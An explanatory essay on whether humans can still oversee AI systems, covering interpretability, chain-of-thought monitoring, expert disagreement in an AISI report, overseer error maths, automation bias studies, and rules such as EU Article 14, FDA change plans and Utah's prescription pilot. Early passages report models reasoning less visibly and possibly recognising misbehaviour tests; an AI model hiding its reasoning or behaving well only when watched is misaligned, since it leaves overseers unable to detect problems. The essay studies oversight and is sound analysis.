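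Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Two leading teams have therefore shifted effort from full explanations, which would close the explanation gap, to partial readings that are useful now. A partial reading can reveal a problem, but it cannot rule one out in the part of the network that nobody has read.

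Demand for such readings is growing because an easier source of evidence, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, is getting worse. Developers read this reasoning, or have other models read it, for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

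AISI had warned of this in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities, and reviewed the research. They looked at practical oversight, which covers auditing models, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. This is easier than scalable oversight, which aims to make judgements good enough for training superhuman systems. They concluded that current methods work fairly well but depend on features of today's models that are likely to disappear unless developers act. They identified more than twenty ways this could happen, such as models keeping their memories as lists of numbers instead of text.

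The report is a structured summary of expert opinion, and its likelihood ratings are judgements. But later findings about Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra fit its main prediction. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes four disagreements among the experts that affect how worried people should be. One is whether developers will switch to designs in which a model does all its reasoning internally. That would remove what may be the best current evidence about language models, though X-ray readers and Go programs never wrote out their reasoning. Another is whether people can prevent harm by watching a model's actions and blocking harmful ones, without knowing the model's reasons.

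The experts also disagreed about how much to trust tests that tempt a model to misbehave, since a model that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test. Finally, they disagreed about training models to be honest and open about their reasoning. Some expect this behaviour to carry over to real use, while others fear that it will hold only in situations like those in training. The same doubt applies to the vault example, where a reporter can be right in every case that people can check and wrong in the rest.

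Taylor also mentions disagreement about how far models will come to rely on concepts that people do not have. This matters a great deal for specialised systems. Nobody can label examples for a probe without knowing the concept, and a translation into text may have no word for it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas learned some of them from examples, but they were among the best players in the world and could check which moves were right using a program whose strength was beyond doubt.

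## The argument that unforeseen abilities weaken oversight, premise by premise

Organisations that use AI systems usually rely on two safeguards: a person who approves the outputs, and an audit that the system has passed. An argument for trusting both of them less has four premises:

1. AI systems sometimes acquire abilities that nobody listed in advance.
2. Audits mainly find what someone thought to test and was able to score.
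3. A human overseer makes a system safer only if that person can tell good outputs from bad ones.
4. In some fields, people can no longer do this.

If all four premises are true, a person's approval or a passed audit gives less assurance than it seems to. Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to trust the audit less, and premises 3 and 4 are reasons to trust the approval less, so someone could reject one half of the argument and still accept the other.

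### Abilities that nobody listed

Premise 1 requires only that AI systems sometimes develop abilities nobody designed, and a few clear cases, such as box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, are enough to establish this. The best-known objection is that many sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed. That is a good reason to doubt claims of suddenness, but it doesn't undermine the premise. An auditor with a list of 20 abilities to test will miss the 21st whether it arrived in one jump or improved slowly over five versions.

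A more serious objection is that an unlisted ability may have no way to affect anything. A diagnostic network may contain enough information to predict a patient's race, but the hospital sees only a probability of disease. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any tools and access. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the access it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using that access to get more. A chatbot that cannot add six-digit numbers can still get the answer if it can open an online calculator. An X-ray reader that has no internet connection and outputs a single number can reach very little.

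However, doctors act on that number, and an unlisted ability can change it. If the network can recognise which clinic took an X-ray, it may report a higher risk of disease for patients of one clinic than for identical patients of another. So for specialised systems, an unlisted ability matters mainly if it affects an output that people use, or if someone later gives the system more access. The known cases do not show how common this is, because researchers rarely write about systems that did nothing surprising.

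### What audits can find without a list

Auditors can sometimes find a failure without knowing in advance what to look for. In open-ended testing, they search for any kind of failure instead of running a fixed set of tests. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness with circular groups this way.

But the search worked because the rules of Go decide who has won. A similar search for weaknesses in an AI system that advises on sea walls would need a way to score bad advice, and nobody has one. The Swedish mammography trial could use the women's later diagnoses as a score, so it could have revealed harm from a shortcut that nobody suspected. Premise 2 is therefore too strong in saying that someone must have thought of the problem. Its other condition, that someone must be able to score the result, is much harder to avoid.

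Monitoring after release can also reveal problems that nobody listed, because users try far more cases than any auditor could. EU law will require this monitoring for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Steptoe, amendments made in 2026 kept the duty to have a monitoring system and plan but dropped a mandatory template for the plan. The European Commission must instead publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

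Monitoring depends on users noticing failures. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses, and users recognise and report one failure in ten. The developer can expect one report per 100,000 uses, during which the system will have failed about ten times. If users cannot recognise a failure at all, they will not report any.

### How an overseer can make results worse

Premise 3 may sound obvious, but it is more demanding than it looks. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. An overseer overrides a share *c* of the wrong outputs, correcting them, and a share *f* of the right outputs, spoiling them. The share of wrong results after the review is

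*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if

*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

An overseer who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones overrides both at the same rate, so *c*/*f* is 1. Their overrides make the results worse whenever the system is right more than half the time. Approving everything would avoid that harm but add no safety.

The better the system, the more discerning the overseer has to be. The table gives the results for an overseer who catches 60% of wrong outputs and mistakenly overrides 2% of right ones:

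| System's error rate | Wrong per 1,000 before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 16 | 96 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

This overseer halves the errors of the first system but more than doubles those of the last. It reduces errors only when the system's own error rate is above about 3%. Oversight can work better than this in practice, because an override may lead to a second opinion instead of a wrong decision. Some errors also do more harm than others, so a hospital might accept several needless scans to avoid one missed cancer.

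### Evidence on human overseers

Experiments have found a similar pattern. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, though the researchers had expected it to do best (MIT Sloan, 2024). The combinations often fell short on decisions but did better on creative tasks (MIT Sloan, 2024).

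How well people and AI worked together depended heavily on which was better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI advice 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Josh Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, concludes that people who do a task badly also supervise it badly. This is a problem for oversight of systems that outperform people, where reviewers most need to know when to step in.

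The comparison is strict, though. The hotel-review team did worse than AI alone but far better than people alone, so an organisation that would otherwise have used only people still gained. Many of the experiments were also short, and a professional with years of practice may learn when a particular system tends to fail.

Reviewers may fail to catch errors even in output they are able to judge, because people tend to trust automated suggestions too much. This tendency, called automation bias, affects even experienced specialists. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about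 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, but the wrong suggestions misled specialists on a task they could otherwise do well.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight. He found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can buy a questionable system, point to the official who signs off each decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would put the burden on the agency instead. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify the algorithm's use and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would then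 review the case.

His proposal is a good response to premise 3 because it treats an overseer's ability as something to measure. The Dratsch experiment suggests that a hospital could do this by slipping known errors into the work its reviewers check and counting how many they catch. This method works only where the hospital knows the right answers, so it cannot test reviewers on outputs that nobody can judge.

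The best evidence that people still add something comes from a study in which they made their own diagnoses instead of approving an AI model's output. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes the study, which covered over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. When the researchers combined the answers, groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because the two make different errors.

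Comparing a system's answers with a doctor's can reveal the system's errors even if the doctor does not understand the system or perform better than it. Suppose each is wrong in 10% of cases, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 100 errors, and the doctor gets 90 of those cases right, so their disagreement draws attention to 90 of the errors. The doctor does need to be able to do the task. An ophthalmologist who can only guess a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina would contribute nothing.

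### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Some medical ethicists object that doctors have always relied on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they had a theory that this would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials later proved the theory wrong. On this view, a hospital will harm patients if it rejects an accurate system because its doctors cannot explain how the system works.

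This is a strong objection to requiring explanations, but premise 3 requires only that people can tell good outputs from bad ones, which a drug trial lets them do by counting who recovers. The comparison does change the premise in one respect, because it shows that people don't always have to judge each output. A doctor who prescribes aspirin doesn't judge whether each tablet will work, but relies on researchers' assessment of the drug's record over many patients. An overseer of an AI system can rely on its record in the same way, as long as the new cases resemble those in the record.

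Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the hospital records, because doctors usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have taken that treatment away. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

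Defenders of unexplained systems reply that the network had correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that a hospital should use it only for that. This is sound advice, but someone has to notice when a planned use is different. Here doctors could notice because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the network had made the same mistake about a pattern that no doctor knew, good results on the old records would have hidden it. An explanation is therefore most useful when people plan to use a system for something its record does not cover.

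The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds convincing reasons against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The distinction is reasonable, but a doctor who approves nearly everything the system recommends adds little protection.

### Limiting a system without judging its outputs

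People can also make a system safer by restricting what it can do. A bank that cannot tell whether its trading program makes good decisions can still cap the amount the program trades each day. Sharkey and colleagues recommend releasing a system in stages, first to trusted testers and then to more people, and auditing every proposal to give it more access. Whoever sets the limits has to know which outcomes would be harmful, but does not have to judge each output.

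This is an exception to premise 3. However, the limits also restrict the benefits, so there will be pressure to loosen them as the system builds up a good record. They also work poorly when the range of reasonable choices includes disastrous ones. A city could forbid its AI adviser to recommend a sea wall lower than four metres or higher than six, but if the right height is six, the adviser could still recommend a four-metre wall and the city would flood.

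### Where people can no longer judge

One reply to premise 4 is that a specialised system can do only limited harm, even if nobody can judge its work. The engineer Eric Drexler made a broader version of this case in 2019. He argued that developers could match the abilities of a single general agent by building many services, each with a bounded task, limited resources and limited time. A service that predicts protein shapes does not need to plan anything else, and people can replace it without changing the others.

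Many of the documented failures fit this view. KataGo lost some games of Go because of its blind spot, and Sakana had to make an embarrassing correction after the AI CUDA Engineer found an exploit. But the harm a system can do depends on how people use it as well as on how narrow its task is. If a system that reads X-rays checks ten million patients and misses a disease in one extra patient per thousand, it misses the disease in 10,000 more people. Connecting services creates another risk, because one service may pass an error to the next, and each team may assume that another has checked for it.

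A second reply is that people can still check many results they could not have produced, such as formal proofs and practical attacks on ciphers. So premise 4 is wrong if it means that people can no longer judge whole fields. It applies better to individual outputs at the time someone has to act on them. Biologists can check only some of ESMFold's structures, and forecasters learn whether a storm forecast was right too late for anyone to change the evacuation.

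AI critics may help people judge some of these outputs, though in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues they helped only judges who checked the critics' objections. People may also lose skills they have now. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI in colonoscopies, in which doctors check the bowel for growths. Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was not a randomised trial, so another change, such as in the mix of patients, may explain the fall. But if AI use did cause it, people can lose the ability to judge a system's work even when the system stops improving.

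### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have their own answers to these problems. European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected performance
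- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

Most of this addresses the explanation gap. Understanding a system's limits and interpreting its output can help an overseer judge it, but even with every tool on the list, they may still be unable to tell whether a particular output is right. The power to override is useful only to an overseer who knows when to use it. But an overseer can use the stop button after seeing signs of trouble, without having judged every output. The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not require evidence that this awareness reduces their errors, which Green would require.

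The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. This rule does address the judgement gap, but for a task people can partly do themselves, since they can compare two faces.

None of this applies yet. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for certain listed purposes, such as remote identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before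 the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an X-ray reader marketed in 2027 without Article 14 ever applying to it.

### The FDA and medical AI that changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worries instead that developers often update AI devices after the agency has reviewed them. Requiring a new application each time would be slow, but letting companies change anything they liked would make the first review pointless. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can describe its planned changes in its application and, if the agency accepts the plan, make them later without applying again.

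Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan should describe the changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. For example, the maker of an X-ray reader might plan to retrain it for a new scanner and promise to release the new version only if it finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of images. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new submission.

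The plan addresses the judgement gap by testing outputs against known answers. It does little about premise 1, because a company can only plan for changes it foresees. If retraining also taught the X-ray reader to recognise which hospital an image came from, the new version could still pass every test in the plan.

Generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a fixed kind of score, is harder to fit into such a plan because its outputs vary more. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, asking for advice on assessing risks, testing devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments and that their advice varied widely. Nick Paul Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency has also made guidance on AI a priority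 for its 2027 financial year.

The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how much an incorrect output would matter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include device makers, supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants it refined. Neither measure covers how easily someone could tell that an output is incorrect. A device that summarises a patient's notes and one that predicts the patient's risk of a stroke in ten years might get the same rating on both. A doctor can check the summary against the notes in minutes, but would have to wait ten years to check the prediction.

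### Utah's prescription pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

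The pilot also limits the harm from a mistake, because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the system's outputs cause, and it may share anonymised data with approved outside auditors. The state does not endorse the technology.

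A system that prescribes wrongly for one patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 patients without an error, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. By the rule of three, a clean record over 500 patients means the error rate is probably below 0.6%. That is reassuring for acne creams, but it might not be for a drug that can kill. The weekly samples are a weaker check. If the doctor looked at 20 cases a week, each sample would have only an 18% chance of including an error at a rate of one in 100.

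These figures assume that the doctor recognises every error. That is plausible for acne, which any dermatologist can assess, though a doctor who has approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may look less carefully at the next ten. The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Main demand | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Overseers can understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Mainly explanation |
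| FDA change plans | Companies specify changes and tests in advance | Judgement, where the right answers are known |
| Utah pilot | Doctors review every case at first, then samples | Judgement, where doctors can recognise errors |

None of them tries to close the performance gap, since people often want a system because it does better than they can.

Utah's stages would be much less useful for a system that predicted heart attacks from patterns in the retina that no doctor can see. A doctor could review the first 500 patients, but the review would measure only how often the doctor agreed with the system. To learn whether the predictions were right, the state would have to follow those patients for years before loosening oversight.
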